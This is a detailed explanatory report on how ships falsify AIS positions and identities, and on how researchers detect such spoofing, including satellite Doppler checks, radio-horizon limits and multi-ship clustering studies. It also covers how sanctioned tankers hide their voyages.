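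The ships are close together when they exchange identities, so neither track needs to show a jump. Both ships go on reporting true positions, and a radar satellite will find a ship in each place, though not the kind its AIS signal describes. NDTV's *How Putin's Shadow Fleet Is Using Fake Identities To Evade UK Seizures* notes that authorities can sometimes see that a vessel's appearance doesn't match its AIS details. Radar could also help, because it shows roughly how long a ship is.

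It is unclear how often ships exchange identities. Neither FleetLeaks nor NDTV names a pair that did so. The main description comes from Joshua Tallis of the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation. Both crews must agree to the exchange, which suggests that Russia may be directing some fishing vessels, but according to the story, even law enforcement agencies do not know who commands them. A researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, reports more AIS manipulation north of Scotland and west of Ireland, and RUSI's *The imitation game* (2026) contains the same statement. That statement concerns manipulation in general, so it does not confirm the identity exchanges.

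A shore station might detect such an exchange from the radio signal. Small imperfections in each transmitter slightly distort its bursts, leaving a "fingerprint" that a crew cannot change by entering another number. Abdul Razak and colleagues recorded ships' signals in the Bosphorus and trained a neural network to recognise the transmitters. They tested it on signals recorded at least ten days later, using 50 bursts at a time, which a moving ship normally sends in about two to eight minutes.

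The team tested the case where a known transmitter sends another known ship's MMSI, much as in a handshake. Checking only whether the transmitter was known did no better than chance, because false and genuine claims both came from known transmitters. When the team instead compared each signal with earlier recordings of the ship whose MMSI it carried, a false claim ranked as more suspicious than a genuine one about 99% of the time.

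Such a test needs raw radio recordings and an earlier sample from the ship, so it would suit an authority watching a strait better than someone using a public map. The fingerprints also appear to drift over time. In a related test for unknown transmitters, an alarm threshold set at the start wrongly flagged 20.9% of genuine traffic ten or more days later. Resetting the threshold with recent genuine traffic reduced the false alarm rate to 5.3%.

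### False tracks added ashore

A false track can also appear on a map without any radio transmission at sea. Many public tracking sites accept data from volunteers who run their own antennas, and commercial services reuse some of that data. *Cyber Pirates Ahoy! An Analysis of Cybersecurity Challenges in the Shipping Industry* (2022) warns that AIS providers forward data with little or no authentication and do not check its source. Someone who can send data into such a network can therefore fabricate a voyage. Ships at sea do not receive the false messages, because the messages are not sent over the radio channel.

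Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* traces the discovery of this route to groups of sailing boats that appeared hundreds of miles out in the Atlantic in 2019 and 2020. Shore antennas had apparently received their signals, although such antennas typically have a maximum range of about 60 miles. The boats were entries in simulated races on a website. Whoever ran the races had generated realistic AIS positions and fed them into a public tracking site, and the positions spread from there to other data services.

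On 4 and 5 February 2021, AIS showed nine Swedish naval vessels on manoeuvres in the Baltic, but the Swedish navy confirmed that the positions were false. The tracks looked genuine at first, but Bergman found a pattern in the accompanying AIS messages that distinguished them from real traffic. Bergman then searched the global data and found the same pattern in track segments for nearly 100 vessels, almost all of them American and European warships, between August 2020 and July 2021.

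Bergman compared tracks of 15 of these ships, from seven countries, with radar and optical images. The images showed no ship wherever the suspicious pattern appeared. When he checked the same ships' normal tracks, he found a ship in the right place every time. This second comparison shows that the images could detect these ships and that the pattern separated false positions from real ones.

Tracking data placed the aircraft carrier *HMS Queen Elizabeth* and five other large warships about 20 miles off Ireland on 17 September 2020. A satellite image from that day showed none of them, and photographs and news reports placed them in port elsewhere. In another case, a radar image did not show the 100-metre survey ship *USNS Bruce C. Heezen* at its reported position, though it clearly showed two trawlers nearby that were 35 and 27 metres long.

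There was no sign that the warships had broadcast the false positions. No satellite received any of them, and a receiver in Gdynia, Poland, reported one ship near Kiel, more than 300 miles away. Bergman suspected a simulator like the one behind the sailing races, but could not establish how the data got in. He first thought a single shore station was responsible, then found that several had reported false positions, some of them within normal range. The other suspected tracks are less certain than the 15 because many did not coincide with a satellite image.

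Whoever made the tracks was careful to place warships mostly where they would normally use AIS. Some tracks showed NATO and allied ships entering Russian territorial waters, and others showed two Russian warships entering those of Ukraine and Poland, so the choice of ships does not reveal who made the tracks. In June 2021 AIS showed the British destroyer *HMS Defender* sailing from Odesa to a naval base in Russian-occupied Crimea while a live webcam showed it in dock. Days later the destroyer did sail past Crimea, and Russia said it had fired warning shots. By then the ship was broadcasting its real position, which would have made it harder to maintain a false account of its route.

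### Authenticating AIS messages

A digital signature would let a receiver check who sent an AIS message. The transponder would hold a secret key and use it to calculate a code from each message. Anyone with the matching public key could then confirm that the code came from that transponder and that nobody had changed the message.

The main obstacle to signing AIS reports is limited space on the crowded radio channel. A common type of signature takes 512 bits, about three times the length of an AIS position report, so signing every report would use several times as much of the channel. *Attacking (and defending) the Maritime Radar System* (2022) cites several schemes designed for AIS, including Protected AIS and Auth-AIS, which is intended to work with existing equipment. Another scheme uses identity-based cryptography, in which the public key is derived from the sender's identity, such as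 its MMSI, so receivers don't need to obtain a separate key for every ship.

*SOS* (2018) proposes a space-saving way to check messages sent over ADS-B, the system aircraft use to broadcast their positions. An aircraft sends its usual messages, then a short code calculated from the whole batch with a secret key. It releases the key only after receivers have stopped accepting new messages made with it. Receivers can then check the batch, and older receivers can still read the ordinary messages. If AIS used this method, the delay would matter to an officer trying to avoid a collision, though hardly to an investigator.

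The VHF data exchange system (VDES), the successor to AIS, has the same functions with a higher data rate and a satellite link, according to *Maritime Communications*. The higher data rate leaves more room for signatures. But ships will not have to switch to VDES, so unsigned AIS could remain lawful for years. Bergman told Nautilus that switching some 200,000 ships would take a very long time. *Cybersecurity of COSPAS-SARSAT and EPIRB* (2023), a study of satellite distress beacons, says the beacons' global protocol is highly unlikely to be replaced and compares it with AIS in this respect. It suggests a workaround for the beacons similar to the signatures or encryption that other researchers have proposed for AIS.

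Digital signatures would be most effective against false data added ashore, because an outsider could not sign a message as a warship. They would also stop a crew from entering another ship's MMSI, provided that the key could not be moved or copied. But somebody could still record a genuine message and send it again later. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026) notes that an AIS position report gives the time only as the second within the minute. The signature would therefore have to cover the full date and time for a receiver to detect the repeated message.

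A valid signature would not prove that the reported position is true. An untampered transponder would sign a false position produced by GNSS spoofing, just as an encrypted VMS unit would transmit one. A crew could also get a valid signature by feeding a false position into its transponder, although sealing the receiver, key and transmitter in one unit would make this harder.

Someone must also issue the keys and withdraw them when a ship is sold or scrapped. Flag States seem the obvious choice because they already assign MMSIs, but a careless registry could give a key to a ship with a false identity. *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the IMO has identified 587 such ships. They should be unable to get a valid key from the country whose flag they claim, which would make them easier to spot once most properly registered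 ships had one.

### Telling falsehood from accident

Some cases remain unresolved even when the position is plainly wrong. Bergman found ships near Nigeria, in the Sea of Azov and elsewhere whose AIS tracks jumped thousands of miles and circled over Point Reyes in California, always at exactly 20 knots. One of them, the crew boat *Princess Janice*, appeared there and over the western United States for about two weeks. Bergman worked out where the receiving satellites had been and showed that the boat had stayed on or near the Nigerian coast.

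A few of these ships were in areas with reported GPS interference, but he did not find the same circles in the tracks of nearby vessels, which he would have expected if a transmitter were affecting the whole area. A fault in the ships' own units would better explain why nearby vessels were unaffected, but it would not explain why ships so far apart appeared over the same headland. The signs below are therefore starting points for an investigation, and more than one cause can affect the same ship.

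| Cause | Usual trace | Who gets false information | What helps to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside interference with GNSS | Many ships in one area jump at the same time | The crew, nearby ships, authorities and map users | The same error in other GPS devices |
| Faulty unit | One ship has a constant offset, mirrored coordinates or erratic jumps | Nearby ships, authorities and map users | An inspection or repair; errors where the ship has nothing to hide |
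| Reused MMSI | Two continuous tracks under one number | Mostly authorities and map users | Flag State records; each ship sends its own true name |
| Deliberate false position | Repeated segments, or an anchorage without drift | Nearby ships, authorities and map users | No ship at the reported position; reception by an antenna too far away |
| Deliberate false identity | A plausible track, but the wrong size or type of ship | Nearby ships, authorities and map users | A sighting of the hull, registry records or a radio fingerprint |
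| False data added ashore | Reports from shore stations only, some of them out of range | Map users, and authorities that rely on the same feeds | No ship in satellite images, and evidence of the real ship elsewhere |

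## Testing whether a broadcast position is true

On 18 January 2023 the *Ginza*, a 176-metre tanker registered in Liberia, passed through the Bosphorus into the Black Sea. Over the next month and a half it broadcast more than 12,000 false positions, many of them along the coast of Bulgaria. For at least part of that time it was probably at the Russian port of Taman, about 400 miles away, where a satellite photographed a ship closely resembling it. SkyTruth (2023) found that three more tankers, the *Tivy Gold*, the *Katsuyama* and the *Loura B*, broadcast false positions in the western Black Sea that spring. SkyTruth identified the false positions by comparing the tankers' broadcast tracks with radar images, the locations of the antennas that received their messages, and the way real ships move.

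These comparisons can show that a position is false. Establishing that the crew falsified it is harder, because counterfeit satellite signals can make a ship broadcast a false position without the crew's involvement. To tell the two cases apart, investigators need to know what positions nearby ships were broadcasting at the time.

### Four tankers in the wrong place

Matching radar images with AIS can reveal broadcasts that give a position where there is no ship, as well as ships that are not broadcasting. Global Fishing Watch's software flags ships over 80 metres long when radar repeatedly fails to detect them at their AIS positions.

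The eleven radar images that missed the *Tivy Gold* came from two periods between February and April. Radar detected the tanker normally before, after and between those periods, so nothing about the hull made it hard to see. Sentinel-1 usually detects more than 95% of ships this large, so if the misses were independent, the chance of missing it all eleven times would be less than one in a hundred trillion.

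The locations of the receiving antennas narrowed down where the tankers really were. An antenna at Kerch, beside the strait between Crimea and Russia, received the false positions of the *Ginza* and the *Tivy Gold*, much as the one at Novorossiysk received the *Loura B*'s. Only a few docks and anchorages were within range of the Kerch antenna, so SkyTruth searched satellite images of them. It found the ship resembling the *Ginza* at Taman from 9 to 11 February, with no AIS signal of its own.

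This method works only where an antenna is receiving signals. The Kerch antenna stopped operating in late March, and SkyTruth never identified which antenna had received the *Katsuyama*'s signals. The tanker's location was unknown until 11 April, when its reported position jumped almost 500 miles east and it began broadcasting a real track towards Taman.

SkyTruth also used the exact repetitions, instant jumps and lack of drift at anchor in the tankers' tracks to establish where each false segment began and ended, which would be difficult with only occasional radar images.

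GPS interference is common in the Black Sea, so it needs to be ruled out as the cause of a false position. SkyTruth thought it might explain some of the *Ginza*'s stray positions, which were scattered around Europe and the South Atlantic, but did not treat these as important. Deliberate falsification is a much better explanation for the long false tracks, which imitated voyages, lasted for weeks and varied a good deal from ship to ship. A single interfering transmitter would tend to displace every ship in a similar way.

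SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch had already used the same methods to identify the *Kapitan Schemilkin*, the first Russian-flagged tanker they found sending false positions. GeoGarage's *Russian tanker falsifies AIS data* (2022) dates the false broadcasts to two periods, 28 May–12 July and 16–21 August 2022. The broadcasts placed the 138-metre tanker off Greece, but radar did not show it there. According to SeafoodSource, its reported course and speed lacked normal variation, and the antennas that received its signals were well out of range of its reported position.

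Commercial satellite images showed a ship of the same size, broadcasting no position, off Malta and later at a power plant in Northern Cyprus. The Shift News' *Russian ghost ship disguised its presence near Malta* (2022) reports that while the tanker was sending false coordinates, it kept broadcasting Malta and Northern Cyprus as its destinations, with estimated arrival times. An analyst can therefore check whether a ship's stated destination agrees with its reported position.

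### How far a ship's signal can travel

A VHF radio signal travels in nearly a straight line, so the curve of the Earth limits its range. The atmosphere bends the signal slightly downwards, and engineers allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is. Two antennas at heights h₁ and h₂, in metres, can then reach each other over a distance of up to about

d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres

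Raymaker and colleagues use this formula to estimate the reach of a GPS spoofing transmitter, and the same geometry applies to AIS. For a shore antenna 100 metres above the sea and a ship's antenna at 30 metres, the distance is 4.12 × (10 + 5.48), or about 64 kilometres. To receive the same ship's signal from 400 miles (about 640 kilometres) away, the shore antenna would have to be more than 22 kilometres above the sea.

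Actual reception ranges vary with the weather, the terrain and the height of the antenna. In Global Fishing Watch's data, nearly all shore reception is within 50 nautical miles (93 kilometres), while *SeaSpoofFinder* gives a typical range of about 200 kilometres for the shore stations in its data. A broadcast position 150 kilometres from the station that received it is therefore weak evidence of falsehood, but one 640 kilometres away is very strong evidence.

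When a station reports a signal from a position too far away for it to receive, a ship may have broadcast a false position, or someone may have fabricated the track without any ship transmitting, as with the false warship tracks. The *Ginza* differs from those cases because satellite images showed a matching ship near the antenna that received its signal.

### Checking frequency and timing

Satellites can test a position far from any shore antenna. A satellite in low orbit moves at more than seven kilometres per second, so it receives a ship's signal at a slightly shifted frequency, just as a listener hears the pitch of a siren change as it passes. Prévost, Coulon and colleagues (2013), in *Ship Localization Using AIS Signals Received by Satellites*, write the received frequency as

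received frequency = transmitted frequency × (1 − v ÷ c)

where v is the speed at which the satellite is moving away from the ship and c is the speed of light. AIS uses frequencies near 162 megahertz. If the satellite is moving away at five kilometres per second, it receives the signal about 2,700 hertz too low. A ship directly to the side of the satellite's path produces no shift at all.

Each measured Doppler shift fits many possible positions. Guo (2014), in *Space-based detection of spoofing AIS signals using Doppler frequency*, explains that these positions form a cone with the satellite at its tip, and the cone meets the sea surface along a curve. A second measurement from further along the orbit gives another curve, and the ship lies where the two cross. If that point is unreasonably far from the position in the AIS message, the ship is probably spoofing.

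Prévost and colleagues combined the frequency with differences in the arrival times of successive messages. They developed the method for ships that send no valid position, for example because their GPS has failed, but it can also check a broadcast position. The method has three main sources of error. The team assumed a typical timing error of 60 microseconds, in which a radio signal travels 18 kilometres. A ship's transmitter may also be about 50 hertz off its nominal frequency, so the method has to estimate this offset along with the position. A single pass usually gives two solutions, one on each side of the satellite's track, and the team chose between them by finding the shortest plausible route across several passes.

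A simulation of 300 ships over 60 days, with five satellites passing overhead in turn, gave an average position error of about 50 kilometres. The error fell to 20 kilometres when the method also predicted each ship's position from its earlier movements. At that accuracy, a tanker 640 kilometres from its broadcast position would be obvious, but a trawler fishing ten kilometres inside a closed area would not.

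Spire's commercial service, *AIS Position Validation*, now makes this comparison routinely. It calculates a ship's position from the frequency and timing of its signals within about 20 minutes. About 80% of the positions it validates lie within 40 nautical miles (74 kilometres) of the ship's reported position. The company processes more than 650,000 of these checks a day and classes about 0.5% of them, or some 3,250, as invalid. These figures are the company's own, and an invalid result can have an innocent cause.

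The timing of a ship's messages offers another check, because AIS units must keep to set intervals and time slots. A working Class A unit sends its position every six seconds at 18 knots, so if a ship reports that speed but transmits every ten seconds, something is wrong with either the unit or the message. *Detection of AIS messages falsifications and spoofing* (Louart, Szkolnik and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that checks each ship's messages against the slot rules and tracks its movement to see whether the reported speeds are consistent. The method worked well on real data and is fast enough to run live. It is most useful against crude imitations of AIS, since a standard unit that receives a false position may still obey all the timing rules.

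None of these tests can show who caused the error. The frequency test gives the same result whether counterfeit GPS signals caused the ship to report a false position or the crew falsified it, because the transmitter is away from the reported position in both cases. The radio fingerprints that Abdul Razak and colleagues recorded do not help either, because they identify the transmitter, which is the ship's own in both cases.

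### What a lone anomaly can mean

Most strange AIS tracks are unrelated to spoofing. Park, Cho and Son (2026), in *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation*, searched 966 million AIS messages from 37,460 ships around South Korea in November and December 2024 for signs of interference with satellite positioning. The South Korean military had reported such interference in the area that November.

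They first removed errors in sending and relaying messages. About a third of the ships had "stale" reports, which reappeared up to a minute or so later with a new time stamp, so a ship that had since moved on seemed to jump backwards. Another 144 identity numbers appeared in two distant places at once, mostly because two ships shared a number.

About a million position reports still implied impossible movement, and 76 ships with persistent faults produced 86% of them. One ship's positions jumped to the same separate patch of sea on each of the 47 days it reported. Only 424 of the reports, about one in 2,400, came from the 48 events in which several ships were displaced together.

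An investigator who sees only one ship's position jump should therefore suspect a fault before a crime or an attack, though the ship's circumstances can change that judgement. Raymaker and colleagues describe the *Hyperion*, a sanctioned tanker whose AIS showed circular tracks on land near Vladivostok. The false positions appeared only when it approached port, and other ships on the same route were unaffected. A local transmitter would have affected those ships too. A fault remains possible, but it is hard to believe that one would appear only near oil ports on a sanctioned tanker.

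### Looking for many ships at once

Raymaker and colleagues used this reasoning in a worldwide search for GNSS spoofing that covered more than 367,000 vessels in the winter of 2024–25. Their program first looks for impossible movement by each ship, then checks whether other ships moved impossibly in the same area at the same time.

The first stage uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object from imperfect measurements. The filter keeps a running estimate of the ship's position and velocity. When a new report arrives, it predicts where the ship should be by assuming constant velocity:

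predicted position = last estimated position + estimated velocity × time elapsed

It compares this prediction with the report and updates its estimate using both. It starts over after any gap longer than seven minutes, because predictions quickly become unreliable without new data.

The program marks a report as anomalous if it is more than 5 kilometres from the predicted position, implies a speed above 60 knots, or is on land. A container ship travelling at 15 knots should move about 0.9 kilometres in two minutes. If its next report, two minutes after the last, is 8 kilometres to the side of the predicted position, the implied speed is about 130 knots, so the report exceeds both the distance and speed limits.

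The limits are deliberately loose because reflected satellite signals can shift a position by a few hundred metres and fast patrol boats can reach 45 knots. After the team removed reports on land or above 60 knots, only 0.3% of the rest were more than 5 kilometres from their predicted positions.

The program records an episode only when at least 70% of the points in a 30-minute window are anomalous, which is 21 of 30 points for a ship with one point per minute. The episode ends only after two hours without an anomaly.

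The second stage compares ships by drawing a line for each episode from the last good position before it to the first good position after it. Where the lines of different ships cross, the same transmitter may have affected them. The program forms a cluster where at least five crossings lie within 50 kilometres of one another. The team chose 50 kilometres because the radio-horizon formula gives a range of 26 to 64 kilometres for plausible antenna heights, though a transmitter on an aircraft would reach further. The program then discards ships that share no time or place with others and keeps the clusters that recur.

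Agreement between ships is informative because their faults are normally independent. If one ship in a thousand had a faulty position at a given moment, the chance that three particular neighbours all had one would be one in a billion, but a transmitter on shore would easily affect all three.

It is very unlikely that the operators of so many unrelated ferries, tankers and cargo ships agreed to falsify their positions. The typical cluster contained ships of five types from 30 flag States, and 72% of them followed the same pattern of displacement. The operators of the sanctioned tankers with driftless tracks in the Black Sea, however, may have coordinated in this way.

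### Thirty-one zones

The program recorded 17,936 episodes on 2,663 vessels, totaling 31,328 hours. The median episode lasted 40 minutes. The episodes formed the 31 persistent zones, which the team graded by the strength of the evidence for spoofing.

| Grade | Zones | Where | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corroborated | 13 | Black Sea (4), East Asian seas (6), Red Sea, Gaza coast, Strait of Hormuz | Distinctive pattern, and outside reports of spoofing |
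| Newly identified | 9 | North Sea and Baltic (5), Gulf of Mexico, Panama Canal, Canary Islands, Caspian Sea | Distinctive pattern, but no outside report that the team knew of |
| Suggestive | 9 | Chinese and Russian rivers (7), Celtic Sea, Adriatic | Several ships affected, but a less distinctive pattern |

The first two grades make up the 22 zones with strong evidence. Ships appeared to sail in smooth circles in 11 zones and to jump onto straight lines in 14. Dozens of ships off Gaza appeared to be at an airport in Jordan. The false positions there came in bursts that coincided with escalations in the fighting, so the team suspects that air defences against drones and missiles caused them and that the ships were not the target.

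To measure false alarms, the team ran the program on 22 of the world's busiest ports, none of which had reported spoofing. It flagged less than 0.1% of vessels at the median port and 0.8% at the worst, Hamburg, where several ships were sharing identity numbers. When the team varied the distance limit from 2 to 10 kilometres, the number of episodes changed by up to a fifth, but the program still found all 31 zones. The requirement that 70% of points be anomalous had a larger effect, and raising it to 90% left only 17 zones.

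These checks show that heavy traffic and arbitrary settings did not create the zones. They do not give an error rate, because nobody has a list of real spoofing events to compare with the results. The paper's peer reviewers made the same objection.

The evidence for the Gulf of Mexico zone seems too weak for its grade. On 31 December 2024, almost 200 ships there appeared to jump due north, south, east or west, in some cases by thousands of kilometres. Raymaker and colleagues consider spoofing the most likely explanation. They reproduced the event with public US data, which makes an error in their commercial feed less likely. However, *SeaSpoofFinder* discards jumps in these directions because an error in a single coordinate can cause them. Activity near the Canary Islands also spiked that day, which would be an odd coincidence if each place had its own transmitter.

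The five zones in the North Sea and Baltic may deserve a higher grade. One is centred near Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, where other researchers have measured interference from ships.

The program cannot detect displacements of less than 5 kilometres, episodes shorter than 30 minutes, or interference that affects only one ship. It probably also misses some ships that jump once and then follow a smooth false track, because the filter adapts to the new track and stops finding errors. When the team changed the program's settings, zones with few ships disappeared first, so the method works less well in quiet waters. These limits matter more for fisheries than for a map of danger to shipping, because a false shift of 3 kilometres can put a trawler on the wrong side of a boundary, and many trawlers work where there is little other traffic.

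### The grounding of the *MSC Antonia*

Before the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in May 2025, its reported track diverged from its real route in the Red Sea and became a perfectly straight line. The salvage and disruption cost millions of dollars.

Raymaker and colleagues found earlier interference of the same form at the same place. On 21 January 2025 the broadcast position of the *Charmous*, a bulk carrier registered in Palau, jumped onto a straight track running north-east from Port Sudan. At least 11 other vessels within 50 kilometres showed the same displacement at overlapping times. The latitudes of the false January tracks matched those of the *MSC Antonia*'s to the fifth decimal place of a degree, or about a metre. Independent faults would not produce such a match, so the same source of interference was probably still operating, or operating again, in May.

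A straight false track is more dangerous than a circle or a sudden appearance at an airport, because officers may believe it. A large ship needs one to two nautical miles to stop or turn significantly, so even a short delay in noticing the error can run it aground. The AIS record shows the false positions but not what the officers on the *MSC Antonia* saw or did, so it cannot establish how much the interference contributed to the grounding. It does show that a routine search of AIS data could have led to a warning months earlier.

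### When several ships share a fault

*SeaSpoofFinder* is a public tool that searches live AIS data from shore stations for the same kind of event. It first looks for jumps that are too long and too fast, and removes common errors such as placeholder identity numbers and coordinates of zero. It then requires at least two ships to jump from the same area, about 10 kilometres in radius, to within about 10 metres of the same spot. Its reported results cover mid-December 2025 to February 2026.

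| | Raymaker and colleagues | *SeaSpoofFinder* | Park, Cho and Son |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Worldwide, from satellites and shore stations | Shore stations in many countries | South Korea's national archive |
| Sign in one ship | Over 5 km from the prediction, over 60 knots, or on land, for most of 30 minutes | A jump that is too long and too fast | Apparent speed of 30 m/s (58 knots) or more |
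| Agreement required | At least five crossings of jump lines within 50 km | Two ships jumping between the same two places | Five anomalies within 10 km and 30 minutes, with 60% of the ships affected |
| Main result | 31 zones | Recurring events in the Baltic, the Black Sea, Murmansk and Haifa, and one episode in Moscow | 48 events |

The two international searches took place a year apart and used different data and rules. Both found circular patterns in the Black Sea, activity near Kaliningrad, and ships near Israel whose broadcasts placed them at the same Jordanian airport. This agreement supports their findings better than any test either team ran on its own results.

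*SeaSpoofFinder* also helps to distinguish false circular tracks from real ones. Around Kaliningrad and Novorossiysk, the circles were smooth, and several ships appeared on the same one. Off Haifa, they were uneven, and each usually belonged to a single vessel, which was probably fishing or manoeuvring.

The tool's false alarms show that the argument from independence can fail because ships with separate equipment still rely on shared stations and networks to relay their messages. Around Amsterdam, the tool detected many events that seemed to recur daily, with some ships briefly appearing as far away as Africa. The developers suspect faulty data rather than spoofing. In another common error, a ship at sea suddenly appears back in the port it left. The tool discards this error when it affects a single ship, as off Fort Lauderdale. When it affects several ships from the same port, the tool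 counts a spoofing event because they all jump from one area to another.

Requiring anomalies to last for a minimum time would remove many of these errors, since the jumps around Amsterdam were brief and Raymaker and colleagues require at least 30 minutes. The South Korean study sets no minimum, and the event it presents as typical of spoofing is unconvincing. On 2 December 2024, two ships about two kilometres apart repeatedly jumped by some 200 metres, while a third ship nearby was unaffected. Raymaker and colleagues would attribute errors of that size to reflected signals or similar causes. Park, Cho and Son themselves call their events only "consistent" with spoofing, because AIS records the position a receiver calculated, not the signal that reached it.

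Measuring the interfering signal directly can confirm that a transmitter was active in an area where ships' AIS positions were anomalous. *Single-Satellite-Based Geolocation of Broadcast GNSS Spoofers from Low Earth Orbit* (2025) reports that its authors had located more than 30 sources of GNSS interference across the Near East, using a pair of satellites with synchronised clocks. But coordinating several satellites is difficult and expensive, so most AIS anomalies probably have no matching measurement.

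### Excuses and false accusations

An operator who fakes a ship's position can blame outside interference, an explanation that is often plausible and sometimes partly true. On 5 July 2025 the *Skipper*, a 333-metre tanker that US forces later seized, appeared to circle an oil terminal on the Iranian coast for 33 minutes. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) attributes this to outside interference. A few hours later the tanker began broadcasting a track that did not resemble real ship movement, and it continued to do so until 9 July. Early on 6 July a radar satellite passed over its reported position and detected no ship, although a tanker of that size should have been easy to see. On 8 July the tracking firm TankerTrackers.com placed it at Iran's Kharg Island oil terminal.

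If the operator had blamed GPS interference for the whole track, the claim would have been hard to believe. The first half hour supports it, but the false track that followed lasted for days and looked quite different from the circles. An investigator could test the claim further by checking whether ships near Kharg Island reported similar false positions at the same time.

This check is less reliable where interference is common. Raymaker and colleagues' program treats a ship as a likely victim of interference if its false positions coincide with those of other ships in a known interference zone, so a ship whose crew falsified its position there could be mistaken for a victim. Sanctioned oil also moves through the Black Sea and the Strait of Hormuz, two of the most persistent zones.

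Interference can also make an honest ship look suspicious. The interference that made the *Skipper* appear to circle an Iranian terminal could do the same to any tanker passing nearby, and a bank or insurer that relied on AIS might wrongly conclude that the tanker had called there. The cruise ship *Astoria Grande* repeatedly appeared to sail in circles off the Russian port of Sochi, and its track became almost unreadable. The operator of a tanker with the same track would have to explain it. A VMS or LRIT record may not clear the ship, since it can contain the same error.

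Jamming, which drowns out satellite signals instead of counterfeiting them, can also make it look as if a crew switched off its AIS. On 26 December 2024, position reports from five ships south-west of the South Korean island of Jeju stopped at the same time and resumed together 16 minutes later. Receivers continued to pick up 356 other ships within about 150 kilometres. Park, Cho and Son conclude that jamming is more likely than five separate decisions to go silent. If only one ship had been there, its gap in the data would have looked the same as a deliberate one.

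## How sanctioned oil tankers hide a voyage

A tanker carrying sanctioned oil rarely needs to hide its whole voyage. The operator may want to conceal a port call, a meeting with another tanker, the origin of the oil or the identity of the ship, and each requires falsifying a different part of the tracking record. The false part therefore often indicates what the operator was hiding.

### From the loading port to the buyer

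Suppose a tanker loads crude at a port under embargo and transfers it at sea to a second tanker, which delivers it to a refinery. The port call is the clearest evidence of where the oil came from. According to the International Bar Association's *Russia's shadow fleet*, Russian tankers hide port calls by switching off AIS or broadcasting false positions. Switching off AIS is simpler, but a bank or insurer may ask about a gap that starts and ends near an oil terminal. A continuous false track, like those of the four Black Sea tankers in 2023, leaves no such gap.

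The place where a false track begins can reveal the hidden destination. An article from the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List, republished by Infomarine, describes tankers that falsified their positions in the Sea of Japan. Most began doing so in about the same place, which fits a call at the Russian port of Vostochny. Others began farther north and east, where Vostochny was an unlikely destination, so they were probably hiding something else.

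The *Atila* appears to have hidden a ship-to-ship transfer. Lloyd's List reports that for periods between 6 and 11 November, the tanker's broadcast course and speed did not match real sailing conditions. Vortexa, a cargo-tracking company, reports transfers of Russian crude near Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast, on the same dates. The two reports support each other, but less strongly than data from two separate sensors would, because cargo trackers also use AIS.

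Tankers also transfer oil at sea for ordinary commercial reasons. In 2022 and 2023, smaller tankers from Russia's Arctic, Baltic and Black Sea ports met off Ceuta to fill very large crude carriers, which took the oil on to China. According to S&P Global data cited by the trade publication Riviera, ships transferred 254,000 barrels a day of Russian crude at sea in August 2024. Analysts could count that oil, so any attempt to hide it had failed.

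A ship-to-ship transfer separates the oil from the record of its loading. The second tanker can broadcast its true position all the way to the refinery, and its track will show no call at an embargoed port. Further transfers and blending with oil from another country make the oil harder to trace. One person interviewed by the BBC described oil that had passed through four or five tankers to obscure its origin and destination. If analysts identify each transfer correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will follow a cargo through four transfers about 41% of the time.

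Operators hide a tanker's identity when its name would cause trouble, usually because it is on a sanctions list. Lloyd's List Intelligence's *The Secret Lives of the Shadow Fleet*, published by a company that sells ship-tracking data, describes tankers that broadcast the IMO numbers of scrapped ships, tankers still in service and ships under construction. A ship under construction has a genuine number but no voyages yet, so no earlier track contradicts the false one. Lloyd's List's *Shadow fleet tankers experiment with stateless identification numbers* reports that other tankers have altered their AIS data to show no country.

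A ship's papers have to agree with the identity it broadcasts. US Coast Guard specialists found a program on one ship that produced images of official stamps to match a new name and IMO number, according to BlackSeaNews' *Берегова охорона США розкрила деталі*.

Evidence from aboard a ship can show whether a false position was deliberate when tracking data can't. A crew member of the tanker *Gale* contacted the International Transport Workers' Federation, and the BBC obtained screenshots taken on board. One from 26 January shows the ship's true position, east of Singapore. Another, from five minutes later, shows a false position about 2,800 miles away, off the Indian state of Gujarat. A third appears to contain instructions for falsifying the position, so outside interference is an unlikely explanation.

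### The *New Konk*

The tanker *New Konk* used several of these methods over four years. *We tracked a North Korean dark ship* (Hastings, Hasani and Goh, 2026) traces its history from 1991, when a Japanese yard built it. South Korean firms operated it on ordinary routes until it passed to new owners. In June 2019 it was photographed transferring oil alongside a ship called the *Vifine*. The companies that owned the two ships shared a Hong Kong address and had registered in the same month.

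The UN's Panel of Experts on North Korea, which monitored compliance with the sanctions, began to follow the ship. The ship regularly took oil from supply ships at sea, and the oil ended up in North Korean ports.

In October 2019 the *New Konk* stopped broadcasting its own IMO number and MMSI. The following year it used the old MMSI of the *Mouson 328*, another ship in North Korea's fleet, which had changed to a new number. Their tracks did not clash because only the *New Konk* was using the old one. But in August 2020 the panel used satellite images to find a ship with the *New Konk*'s shape and dimensions that was broadcasting as the *Mouson 328*. The *New Konk* later visited a shipyard in the Chinese province of Fujian, where its deck was changed from red to green. It left with a new name, *F.Lonline*, and another MMSI.

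In April 2023 the ship stopped transmitting in the East China Sea. Ten days later its AIS signal placed it off southern China, but Hastings and colleagues found from satellite imagery that it had not moved. An image from 8 April shows it in Sansha Bay, on the Fujian coast, preparing to deliver sanctioned oil. Anyone relying on AIS would have seen a gap and then an ordinary reappearance, and would have looked for the ship in the wrong place.

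The identification depends on the hull's appearance, which is less conclusive than a visible IMO number. But owners can paint over that number, and the panel had matched the same hull to a false identity before. The conflict between the satellite image and the broadcast position is therefore strong evidence that the position was false.

### Four trades compared

North Korea uses its fleet to import oil, whereas Iran, Venezuela and Russia use theirs to export it. The UN sanctions on North Korea bind every member country, so its suppliers have little lawful trade to blend into, and a ship that supplies it needs to hide its identity for years at a time.

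Iran sells most of its oil to China, despite US sanctions. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, found in February 2026 that enforcement had done little to reduce these exports. Since then the United States has blockaded Iran's ports, and Hastings and colleagues report that Iran uses its shadow fleet to evade the blockade as well.

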